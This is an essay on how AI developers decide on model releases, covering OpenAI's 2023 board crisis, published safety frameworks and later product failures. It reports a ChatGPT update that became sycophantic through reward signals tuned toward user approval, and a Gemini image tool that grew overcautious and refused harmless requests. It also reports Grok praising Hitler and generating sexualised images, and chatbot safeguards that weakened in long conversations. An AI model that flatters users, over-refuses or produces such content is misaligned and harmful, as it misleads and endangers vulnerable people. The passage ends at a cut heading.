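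Microsoft had less to lose than an ordinary investor because it owned the computers and had negotiated access to OpenAI's technology. If OpenAI's staff moved to Microsoft, it could continue much of the work itself. Microsoft could therefore offer them a way to leave the nonprofit's control, even though the nonprofit structure was supposed to resist Microsoft's commercial pressure.

That left the directors to choose between giving in and letting the company collapse. Sutskever recalled a meeting in which executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. Her answer follows from the directors' legal duty, which was to the mission and not to the company's survival, but it was a poor way to win over employees. And if the staff had rebuilt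 the company inside Microsoft, the directors would have destroyed OpenAI without slowing the technology or keeping any say over it.

A simpler explanation is that the directors handled Altman's removal badly. They gave no examples to support their statement, they surprised their largest partner, and their interim chief executive wanted Altman back. Sutskever called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. He had expected employees not to feel strongly either way. The board would have had a better chance of making the removal last if it had prepared its evidence and found a committed successor. But Microsoft would still have offered the employees jobs, and they would still have had a financial interest in their shares, so better preparation might only have prolonged the dispute.

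Dismissal was also a very severe sanction for the problem the directors described. They had no established procedure for smaller steps, such as requiring the DSB's paperwork before each launch or delaying a release until they had seen the test results. OpenAI's next two reforms moved toward such procedures.

### The Preparedness Framework of December 2023

Less than a month after Altman's return, OpenAI published its first safety framework, the Preparedness Framework (beta). Anthropic had published a similar policy in September. OpenAI (2023) committed to track four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act, copy itself or do AI research without people. It would score each risk as low, medium, high or critical. A model would score high for weapons, for example, if it could meaningfully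 help someone with basic training in biology create a biological threat.

Every model got two sets of scores, one without safeguards and one with them. The first set determined how well OpenAI had to protect the model against theft. In the second set, the score for the worst category determined what OpenAI could do with the model.

| Worst score with safeguards in place | Release | Further development |
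|---|---|---|
| Low or medium | Allowed | Allowed |
| High | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Critical | Not allowed | Only work that makes the model safer |

OpenAI would repeat the tests before, during and after training, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled. It called its definitions of the levels speculative and expected to revise them.

The framework also set out who would decide. A Preparedness team ran the tests and sent a monthly report to the company's leadership, the board of directors and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of staff from across the company. The SAG judged the evidence in each case. Its chair forwarded the case to the leadership, with proposed next steps and reasons, and sent copies to the board. The chief executive or a delegate made the decision. The board could reverse it and order a different course. If a severe risk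 developed suddenly, the Preparedness team could ask the SAG for an urgent review.

This fixed one weakness the crisis had exposed. The directors were now supposed to receive reports and decisions without having to ask for them, so they would depend less on what Altman chose to mention. Employees would also be able to see most of the documents, which gave them a chance to notice a skipped step. OpenAI also promised safety drills at least once a year and independent audits of its test results.

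But the leadership kept most of the power. It appointed the SAG's members and chair, in consultation with the board, and membership rotated every year. OpenAI stated that the leadership could also decide without the SAG, and that the SAG could not "filibuster", meaning block a decision by delaying its advice. Changes to the framework went through the same procedure, so the chief executive could approve a change to the rules that bound him. The board could reverse any of these decisions, but they stood unless the directors acted, and the previous directors had just lost their seats after overruling management on a larger matter.

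The first big launch under the new rules was GPT-4o in May 2024. Members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the new tests to meet a launch date that OpenAI's leaders had set, according to a Sun Journal article that cited three people familiar with the matter. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. The company said that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. In August it published the results, which put the model at medium risk overall, low enough for release. Even if that score was right, a test has little influence on a release decision when the launch date is already fixed.

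### The Safety and Security Committee

Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly ran OpenAI's Superalignment team, left in the same week as the GPT-4o launch. The team studied how humans could keep control of AI systems more capable than themselves. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team. The company had promised it a fifth of the computing power secured by 2023, but Fortune later reported that the team never received that share.

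On May 28, OpenAI (2024) announced that its board had formed a Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Taylor chaired it, and the other directors on it were D'Angelo, Altman and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The five staff members were Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist; Matt Knight, the head of security; and three leaders of safety work, Aleksander Madry on preparedness, John Schulman on alignment and Lilian Weng on the safeguards built into OpenAI's products.

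Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined the committee in June when he became a director. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its first task was to review and further develop OpenAI's safety processes over 90 days.

In this form the SSC could hardly check management. Altman made the release decisions under the Preparedness Framework and now sat on the committee that advised the board about them. The committee's five staff members worked for him. Directors now worked directly with the people who had the most technical knowledge, which the old board had not done, but an employee might hesitate to criticise a launch plan in front of the chief executive who had approved it.

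OpenAI changed the committee's membership and powers after the review. On September 16, it announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee of the board. Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and a board member since August, became chair. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed, while Altman, Taylor and the five staff members left. OpenAI declined to comment on Altman's departure from the committee.

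The company's leadership would now brief the SSC on the safety tests for each major release. The committee would also receive reports on models already in use and approve a new framework with defined launch criteria. Most importantly, it could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. However, OpenAI wrote that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", which left some doubt about whether it could delay a release if the other directors objected. OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 later gave the committee's powers a firmer basis.

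Delaying a launch is a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive, so the decision should be easier to sustain. Employees are unlikely to resign together over a three-week delay, and Microsoft would have little reason to hire them all. The default still favours release, because a launch goes ahead unless the SSC objects. The only review OpenAI described in 2024 was of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which it had released in preview four days before the announcement. The SSC had reviewed the criteria and test results for o1, but OpenAI did not report any requests for changes. The SSC is not publicly known to have ordered any delays in 2024.

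The committee needed reliable evidence from people inside the company to use this power well, but many of those people were leaving. OpenAI moved Madry to other work in July, Schulman left for Anthropic in August, and Weng left in November. Three of the five staff members on the original committee had therefore left their safety posts within six months. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for advanced AI, resigned in October, and OpenAI dissolved his team. Campbell, a member of the team, testified that she left because she could not find another role at OpenAI focused on the work she wanted to do. She had also worried that the directors who joined after the crisis had less AI safety experience than those they replaced. Kolter's appointment partly addressed that concern, but he and his colleagues were part-time directors who would learn about a model mainly from briefings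 by the executives who wanted to launch it.

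## Written rules on who decides, 2024 to 2026

When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, Anthropic was the only large developer that had published a safety framework. Two years later, twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Most of the twelve published their frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more have signed since.

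The signatories promised to publish a framework before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. They would define what level of risk was intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. Each company also promised to assign roles, responsibilities and resources, but it could choose who made the decisions.

The commitments did lead companies to put rules in writing. The current edition of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) cites them as its origin, and the first edition came out in the month of the deadline. All twelve frameworks contain something METR counts as accountability. For some companies this is a procedure with named officers, while the passage METR quotes for Google is about sharing information with governments.

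However, nobody could enforce the commitments. Google had pledged in Seoul to be open about how it tested its models for safety, but in April 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that it had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests.

METR's list includes no Chinese developer, although Zhipu AI, a company based in Beijing, was one of the original sixteen signatories.

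### OpenAI's procedure, step by step

OpenAI replaced its first framework in April 2025 and rewrote it again in 2026. The 2025 version assigned each step to someone.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also made release decisions depend more on people's judgment. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could not release a model that still scored "high" with its safeguards in place. It had planned to get that score by rerunning the capability tests on the protected model, an approach it now called flawed. Under the 2025 rules, it could release a model with High capability if people judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

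The procedure began with automated tests. For each test, OpenAI set a score in advance that would suggest the model had reached a capability threshold. Staff sent the results to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) in a Capabilities Report. The group could decide whether the model had reached the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by outsiders. The group considered the scores but was not bound by them, since a test can be unreliable.

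If the model had reached a threshold, the SAG also needed a Safeguards Report. The report listed the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, the safeguard against each one, the evidence that it worked, and the risk that remained. For a model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon, the report might argue that the model refuses such requests, that monitoring catches people who get around the refusals, and that only vetted laboratories can use a less restricted version.

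The SAG then had three options: recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI asked it to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The options did not include simply recommending against release, though demanding safeguards that nobody had yet built would have had the same effect.

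The recommendation went to the company's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive chose. The leadership could approve or reject it, and was responsible for accepting any residual risk. As in 2023, the leadership could also decide without the SAG.

The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversaw the leadership and could review its decisions and demand reports. Under the framework, only the board could reverse a decision, and it could also order a different course. OpenAI had announced in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release, but this power was not in the framework.

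OpenAI also dropped the 2023 requirements for monthly reports to the board and copies of SAG cases, along with the board's say in who joined the SAG. The reports may have continued in practice, but dropping the requirement was odd after the 2023 crisis.

OpenAI had a fast track for urgent cases. If its understanding of a severe risk changed suddenly, it could ask the SAG to process a report at once, and the SAG's chair would work with the leadership on an immediate response. OpenAI set no deadline and did not specify who could make the request. The fast track also gave the SAG no emergency power to restrict a model, so an emergency restriction still depended on reaching the leadership quickly.

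The SAG settled a few matters itself. It approved the descriptions of how each kind of harm could happen, and in doubtful cases it decided whether the framework applied to a model at all. The decision on whether the framework applies can matter more than the later steps. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report in the week of the update because the company did not consider it a frontier model.

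OpenAI's procedure only partly covered internal deployment. It applied to an agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) used only inside the company if the agent was a substantial advance on earlier systems. A model with High capability in cyberattacks needed safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. At the Critical level, OpenAI also required safeguards during development. Staff could use other new models internally before the SAG had seen a report on them.

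### When a competitor releases a riskier model

OpenAI also reserved the right to lower its own requirements. This adjustment clause applied if another developer released a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm this rigorously. It could then change the safeguards it required for that capability, on three conditions:

- The change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
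- OpenAI would publicly acknowledge the change.
- OpenAI's safeguards would remain more protective than the competitor's, and it would share information to support this.

The argument for the clause is based on marginal risk. Once a competitor offers the same help without safeguards, a strict filter at OpenAI may mostly hinder honest biologists. A company that expects such pressure also does better to write down its conditions in advance than to invent an exception in the week of a launch. If it has to announce the change, outsiders can object.

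Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that the company was signalling that "none of what they say about AI safety is carved in stone". Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, said the race to the bottom was speeding up.

The conditions address part of this criticism. Two companies that both followed the clause could not keep undercutting each other, because each would have to stay more protective than the other. But if one careless company had no such rule, all the others could weaken their safeguards to just above its level. For example, if a careless competitor's safeguards stopped 60 out of 100 attempts to get help with a weapon, OpenAI could weaken its own from stopping 99 to stopping 65 and still meet the third condition.

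Only the first condition could then prevent a large drop, and it is vague because OpenAI did not define a meaningful increase in risk. The leaders who wanted to launch would also have made the final judgment. Even if OpenAI judged the competitor's safeguards correctly, the extra risk might not be small, since some attackers would not have found the competitor's model or managed to use it.

In OpenAI's ordinary reviews, the SAG also considered competitors' models when it judged whether safeguards were sufficient. It looked at the risk those models already posed and any public evidence about their safeguards. The three conditions did not apply to this judgment. OpenAI promised to publish its reasoning for major releases, but readers might not be able to tell how much the comparison had affected the judgment.

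### Google DeepMind's unnamed decision-maker

Google has updated its *Frontier Safety Framework* three times since May 2024, adding more detail about risks than about who decides. The February 2025 version (Google DeepMind, 2025) required the "appropriate corporate governance body" to approve a safety case before general release. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a model's risks are acceptable. In version 3.1 (Google DeepMind, 2026), the "appropriate governance function" decides whether the residual risk is acceptable, but the document does not identify this function. Its new governance section is one paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures.

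A commentary titled *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), welcomes much of the update but calls this section thin. The section doesn't specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

At Google, DeepMind's launch review forum approves model releases. Google also has an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of Alphabet's board, which advises both groups on the long-term risks of more general AI. A company may therefore have assigned a responsibility that its framework leaves out, but outsiders cannot check whether the right person carried it out.

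Google is more specific about internal deployment. If a model could help users build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, Google requires approval of the residual risk only for external release, because it considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with misuse by employees. A model that could speed up AI research or escape human control could cause harm without any malicious user, so Google also requires approval before "high-risk" internal use, such as building the company's security systems or automating AI research.

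Google also takes competitors into account, with fewer conditions than OpenAI. It reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. It does not promise to announce when this reasoning affects a decision.

### Microsoft separates the decision from the product team

Microsoft assigns the final decision on release to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or their delegates. They receive the results of tests run before and after safeguards were added, and a recommendation for release. The recommendation must show that the safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the release will be secure. Microsoft does not state who writes the recommendation.

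These officers must also judge whether staff prepared the recommendation in good faith, with a real attempt to find out what the model could do. This duty is useful because it gives executives a reason to ask how hard the testers tried. Without it, they could read only the conclusion and later say that the evidence looked fine.

The decision therefore belongs to executives whose job is governance rather than shipping models, though they report to the same chief executive as those who ship them. The framework is subject to internal audit and board oversight, but Microsoft does not explain whether the board can reverse a particular release. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot reduce enough.

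Microsoft's framework applies to models it develops and to other companies' models it has substantially retrained. Microsoft tests these models several times during training and again before deployment, but has no separate approval step for internal use.

### Meta gives both jobs to one executive

In its first framework, Meta assigned release decisions to "a leadership team". Under the second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the Chief AI Officer oversees the whole process of testing and safeguards. A Director of Alignment and Risk runs it day to day, supervised by the Chief AI Officer. This version is undated, but it was probably in force by April 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had tested its Muse Spark model under an updated safety framework.

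Naming the officers makes it easier to hold someone responsible, but Meta's text is inconsistent about their powers. One passage allows either the Chief AI Officer or the director to approve a deployment, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The second passage suggests that the Chief AI Officer could launch a model over the director's objection, and nothing in the first prevents this.

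Meta's Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, is responsible both for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release and for leading the company's effort to build better models and catch up with competitors. Weiss (2026), in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, described a July launch as part of an accelerating push under Wang and reported Meta's claim that the new version outperformed earlier products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The arrangement in the EU Code's safety chapter would separate Wang's two responsibilities.

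Meta also uses a lines-of-defence model, an internal governance team periodically reviews its risk practices, and the board oversees product and regulatory compliance. The framework does not say that any of these can block a particular model. Meta counts internal deployment as a type of deployment, and promises to assess the catastrophic risks of internal use regularly and, where appropriate, to send summaries to the authorities.

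### Amazon and xAI

According to the passages METR quotes, Amazon's testing team must report any model that crosses a critical threshold to the senior vice president in charge of the model's developers, the chief security officer, and legal counsel. Senior leadership then approves the safeguards and makes a "go/no-go" decision. Because the security chief and legal counsel also receive the report, the senior vice president cannot conceal it alone. But "senior leadership" could mean almost any of the company's top executives.

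The passages from xAI say much less about authority. The company assigns "risk owners" to handle the risks it identifies, and it lists steps it may take in an emergency, such as cutting off users or temporarily shutting down a system. It does not specify who decides on a release or who would order a shutdown.

### The rules side by side

At Anthropic, which is also in the table, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) carries out the company's framework, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which has no financial stake in the company, helps select the board. The entries for Anthropic, Amazon and xAI are based on passages METR quoted in December 2025, and "not stated" in those rows means that the quoted passages do not address the point.

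| Company and version | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Is internal deployment covered? | Who may change the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | SAG | Chief executive or delegate | Board | Partly: major new agents, large-scale use of models with High cyber capability, and Critical models | Leadership, after the SAG's recommendation |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Not stated | An unnamed "governance function" | Not stated | Partly: high-risk uses of models that could speed up AI research or escape control | Unnamed governance bodies review changes; final approval not stated |
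| Microsoft, February 2026 | Not stated | Executives in charge of AI governance, or delegates | Not stated; the board has general oversight | Not stated | Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes; final approval not stated |
| Meta, second version | Not stated; product teams and other specialists review the risks | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | Not stated; the board has general oversight | Yes, as a type of deployment | Director prepares updates under the Chief AI Officer; final approval not stated |
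| Amazon | Not stated; the testing team reports results | Senior leadership | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| xAI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Not stated; internal teams comment on reports | Chief executive and RSO | Not stated | Not stated | Board, in consultation with the LTBT |

Where the companies name people, they assign them similar roles. Staff test the model and advise, executives decide, and directors receive information or hold a power they can use if needed. OpenAI is the only company in the table with a written rule that the board can reverse a decision. Directors of the other companies could presumably intervene under ordinary company law, but no published rule specifies when staff should bring a model to them.

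Some developers use other arrangements. At Naver, a South Korean internet company, a working group decides which risks to take to the board, and the board or its risk committee makes the final decision, according to METR. NVIDIA, the chipmaker, has described separate risk management teams with authority to intervene in development schedules and launch decisions. At Cohere, a Canadian developer, the chief executive has delegated the final say to the chief scientist. These companies release fewer of the most advanced models than OpenAI or Google, so they have had fewer chances to use their rules to stop a very profitable launch.

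### Should executives decide?

One reason to leave the decision to executives is speed. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was releasing improved models more often than ever, and a board that meets every few weeks cannot study each one. Someone also has to be able to restrict a model before the directors next meet if users find a way to get weapons advice from it.

Executives also know more about the model than directors do. They can question the people who ran the tests, and they have probably seen earlier versions of the model fail. A director who has read a 30-page summary may be more independent than the chief executive but less likely to notice that a crucial test is missing.

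Having one named person accept the risk also makes it clear whom to blame, while a large committee can leave no member feeling responsible. This argument only works if somebody with power over the executive learns about the decision and is willing to act. Most companies do not publish who approved a particular model, and several frameworks let the executive delegate the decision.

The main argument against letting executives decide is that they face commercial pressure. An executive sees the effects of a delay immediately, in lost sales and disappointed staff, but much of the damage from a disaster would fall on people outside the company. Suppose that a three-week delay would cost a company $50 million and remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that does $200 billion of damage. The delay would prevent $200 million of expected damage, so it is worth it for society. But if the company could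 lose at most $20 billion, its own expected loss from the accident is only $20 million, so it expects to save money by launching on time. An executive who cares about strangers, or about the company's reputation, may still choose to wait despite this financial incentive.

The pressure also weakens the case for leaving the decision to the executives who know a model best, because they have often spent a year promising it to customers and investors. When the launch date is already fixed, as it was for GPT-4o, even a well-informed executive has strong reasons to interpret an ambiguous result as favorable.

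Directors of an ordinary company also answer to shareholders, so moving every decision to the board would not solve this. A more practical change is to have people who don't build the product make the decision, as Microsoft does, or to require a second signature, as Anthropic does with its Responsible Scaling Officer. How useful a second signature is depends on whether the signer can refuse without losing their job. A board that can reverse decisions is a good backup, but only if it hears about a release before launch.

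### Who can rewrite the rules

A framework binds an executive much less if that executive can change it. OpenAI's leadership kept that power in 2025. Of the policies METR quotes, only those of Anthropic and Magic, a small developer of coding models, clearly require the board to approve changes. Magic's requirement applies to raising its thresholds or changing the tests behind them.

Companies have used this freedom both to tighten their rules and to loosen them. In 2026, Google added lower thresholds that trigger a response before a risk becomes severe. Meta added loss of human control to the risks its framework covers. But in its first framework, Meta had promised to stop development if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. The second framework allows development to continue once safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and the Chief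 AI Officer oversees the process for judging whether they have.

OpenAI's 2025 update to its framework removed persuasion from the risks it tracked and gave less priority to the safety drills the company had promised in 2023. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the framework no longer required tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. He was still glad that OpenAI had updated the framework, and pointed out that the company was not strictly required to do so. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their models came close to posing it.

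A company may have good reasons to drop a test that does not work or a threshold that made sense only for weaker models. OpenAI and Microsoft publish a list of changes with each new version of their rules, so outsiders can see what was removed. The lists are less useful for judging why a rule changed, because the people who approved the change may also have had a model waiting for release.

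## Harms found after launch and what companies changed, 2024 to 2026

Developers wrote their safety frameworks mainly to prevent catastrophes, but most of the products that hurt people or embarrassed their makers between 2024 and 2026 did so in more ordinary ways. One chatbot flattered its users, another praised Hitler, and a third had written rules that allowed it to flirt with children. The frameworks barely covered such behaviour. Product managers, policy staff and lawyers decided what to allow, and the public mostly learned about their rules afterwards.

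As with Bing's chatbot in 2023, the companies had usually run some checks and often had some warning. The best documented case is an update to ChatGPT.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the spring of 2025 about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and GPT-4o was its default model. OpenAI updated the model every few months, mainly to adjust its personality and make it more helpful. On April 25 the company finished rolling out a version that turned out to be sycophantic, meaning that its responses tended to please users at the expense of honesty. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

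Within days, OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. On May 2 it published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), in which it admitted that it had launched the update despite its own testers' unease.

OpenAI shapes these updates partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and the weight on each signal affects how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward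 signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how changes that seem harmless separately can cause a problem together. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, the frank answer scores higher. If one change moves 15% of the weight to user approval, the frank answer still scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.645. A second change of the same size gives the same result when engineers test it alone. But the two changes together move 30% of the weight, and the flattering answer then scores higher, by 0.69 to 0.68.

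### Good scores and uneasy testers

Before the launch, OpenAI ran the update through fixed sets of questions on maths, coding, chat and personality, and the results were generally good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health, and tested whether potentially frontier models could help with cyberattacks or bioweapons. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for a while, and OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

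OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. However, the company judges these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to the training. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on such a test, so the result was much weaker evidence than it looked.

OpenAI has experienced model designers talk to the model, a step it calls a "vibe check". Some of them said the model felt slightly off and some worried about its tone, but nobody identified sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had to choose between acting on these vague concerns and relying on the good quantitative results. It launched the update and later called this "the wrong call". Neither account names the person who made the decision.

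OpenAI's decision to follow the metrics over its testers' impressions is understandable. A feeling that something is off is hard to defend in a launch meeting, and a company that delayed a launch for every such feeling would release very little. OpenAI also had no formal rule that testers could cite to block a launch over a problem with the model's personality.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that Altman and other leaders had already received a wave of emails in March, before the April update, from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Going back to the previous version could therefore undo the sudden change, but it probably wouldn't fix the whole problem.

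### The rollback and the new rule

OpenAI monitored the update over the weekend and by Sunday, April 27, could see that the updated model was behaving badly. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, because this was the quickest way to reduce the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

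The company then changed its review process to formally treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a proxy measurement or testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also added sycophancy tests, planned to offer some updates first to users who volunteered, and promised to announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

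Under this rule, the testers' complaint in April would have carried much more weight. But OpenAI did not say who would decide whether a complaint was serious enough, or whether an executive could overrule the testers as before. Outsiders can verify part of the change. For example, OpenAI published sycophancy results in the GPT-5 system card, the safety testing report released with the model in August 2025. But outsiders can't tell from a system card whether anyone objected to a launch or what happened to the objection.

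### Google's image generator, February 2024

Google had made a similar mistake a year earlier. Image generators often draw doctors, for instance, as white men, so Google tuned the one in its Gemini chatbot to show a range of people. The tuning also affected prompts where that made no sense, and some users who asked for German soldiers from 1943 got Black and Asian people in Nazi-style uniforms. On February 22, three weeks after launching the feature, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

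Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive in charge, wrote the next day that the tuning had not accounted for such cases and that the model had become far too cautious, refusing harmless requests. Google had evidently prepared for one kind of bias but not for the effects of overcorrecting it. Google did not say who had approved the launch or whether anyone had warned against it.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called the results unacceptable in a memo to staff. He promised structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process and more thorough testing. His promise was broader than OpenAI's later one, since structural changes could include a new decision-maker, but Google published no description of the new process. That October, Google moved the Gemini app team into Google DeepMind. It said the main purpose was to improve feedback and get new models into the app faster.

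Gemini began generating images of people again in late August 2024, at first only for paying customers and without photorealistic images of identifiable people. Anyone with an account could check these limits, but the public could not see the reformed launch process.

### Meta's approved rules for chatbots

In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported that Meta's own rules allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. The rules were in an internal document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors what the chatbots could say. The document also allowed the chatbots to write false information about real people, as long as they acknowledged that it was untrue.

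According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it. Meta has never explained why these reviewers left the passages in. Each group may have read only the parts that concerned it, or some reviewers may have thought the examples were fine. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and called the examples erroneous. It removed them after Reuters asked about them, but declined to share the revised version.

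Two weeks later, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, disordered eating or romance with teenagers. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it worked on a new version with parental controls. The same month, Reuters reported on filings in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta. The state alleged that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had rejected tighter limits for minors that his staff wanted. Meta accused the state of choosing documents selectively. If the allegation is true, more reviewers would not have helped much, because the chief executive had already decided.

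### Grok in 2025 and 2026

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that also replies publicly to users of the social network X. On July 8, 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI deleted posts, and apologised four days later. It blamed a change to the code around the model. The change, which was active for 16 hours, added instructions to be unafraid of offending people and to match the tone of the post Grok was answering, so Grok also matched the tone of extremist posts.

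Testing the underlying model would not have revealed this, because the model had not changed. If a company reviews only new models, whoever edits the code can change the instructions given to a model without review.

xAI should have known this by July. In May Grok had kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI had blamed an unauthorised edit to the prompt. It had promised to publish Grok's prompts, make sure employees couldn't change them without review, and have staff monitor the bot around the clock. Less than two months later, a harmful change either passed that review or bypassed it, and xAI did not explain which. Publishing the prompts did at least let outsiders read some of the instructions. It could not show them who had approved those instructions.

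The next failure came around the start of 2026, when users got Grok to edit photos of real women, and sometimes children, so that they appeared undressed or in bikinis. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Here too there had been a warning, in August 2025, when a reporter for The Verge found that xAI's video generator made topless clips of Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity. CNN reported that Musk had complained internally about restrictions on the image tool, and that three members of xAI's small safety team had left shortly before the scandal.

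xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, then said in mid-January that it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. By that time Indonesia and Malaysia had restricted access to Grok, and authorities in Britain and California had opened investigations. Reuters reporters later tested the new limits on photos of themselves and colleagues and still got sexualised images from most of their requests. The company restricted the product, at least on paper, and announced no change to who approves its features.

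### ChatGPT users in distress

The harm to vulnerable ChatGPT users built up over months of private conversations, and no single launch explains it. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI, saying ChatGPT had given him information about suicide methods in his final months, according to The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT’s new parental controls* (2025). Adam died two weeks before the sycophantic update, so that update can't have caused his death. ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) reported that by August 2026 OpenAI faced a series of lawsuits over young people who had been harmed or had died.

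OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards could weaken during long conversations, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*. A model can therefore pass tests made up of single questions and still go wrong after several hours with the same unhappy person. The company planned to send conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* said these models followed safety guidelines more consistently. In 2026 OpenAI described "safety summaries", a method to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time.

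On September 29, 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls. When a parent links their account to a teenager's, the teenager's account automatically gets added protections against graphic content, and the parent can adjust other settings. Parents can't read the conversations, but OpenAI may notify them if its system and human reviewers detect acute distress. Teenagers can unlink the accounts at any time, although Thurrott noted that the parents then get a notice. Families who set up the controls can make a few decisions that OpenAI used to make.

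The following month OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its more than 800 million weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025). That is about 1.2 million people a week, so even a rare kind of bad answer can reach many people at risk. The figure does not measure harm from ChatGPT, since many of these people would have been in crisis anyway and some may have got useful help.

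OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on a new version of its default model, and said in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that this had reduced poor responses by 65 to 80%. The company defined and measured poor responses itself. In an *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, it added tests for emotional reliance and mental health to its published results. The tests are based on cases its models had handled badly, so the scores can be used to compare models but not to estimate how often ChatGPT fails in normal use. Still, emotional reliance had been a research topic in April and was not part of launch testing, and by October OpenAI was publishing scores for it.

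### A council that can advise

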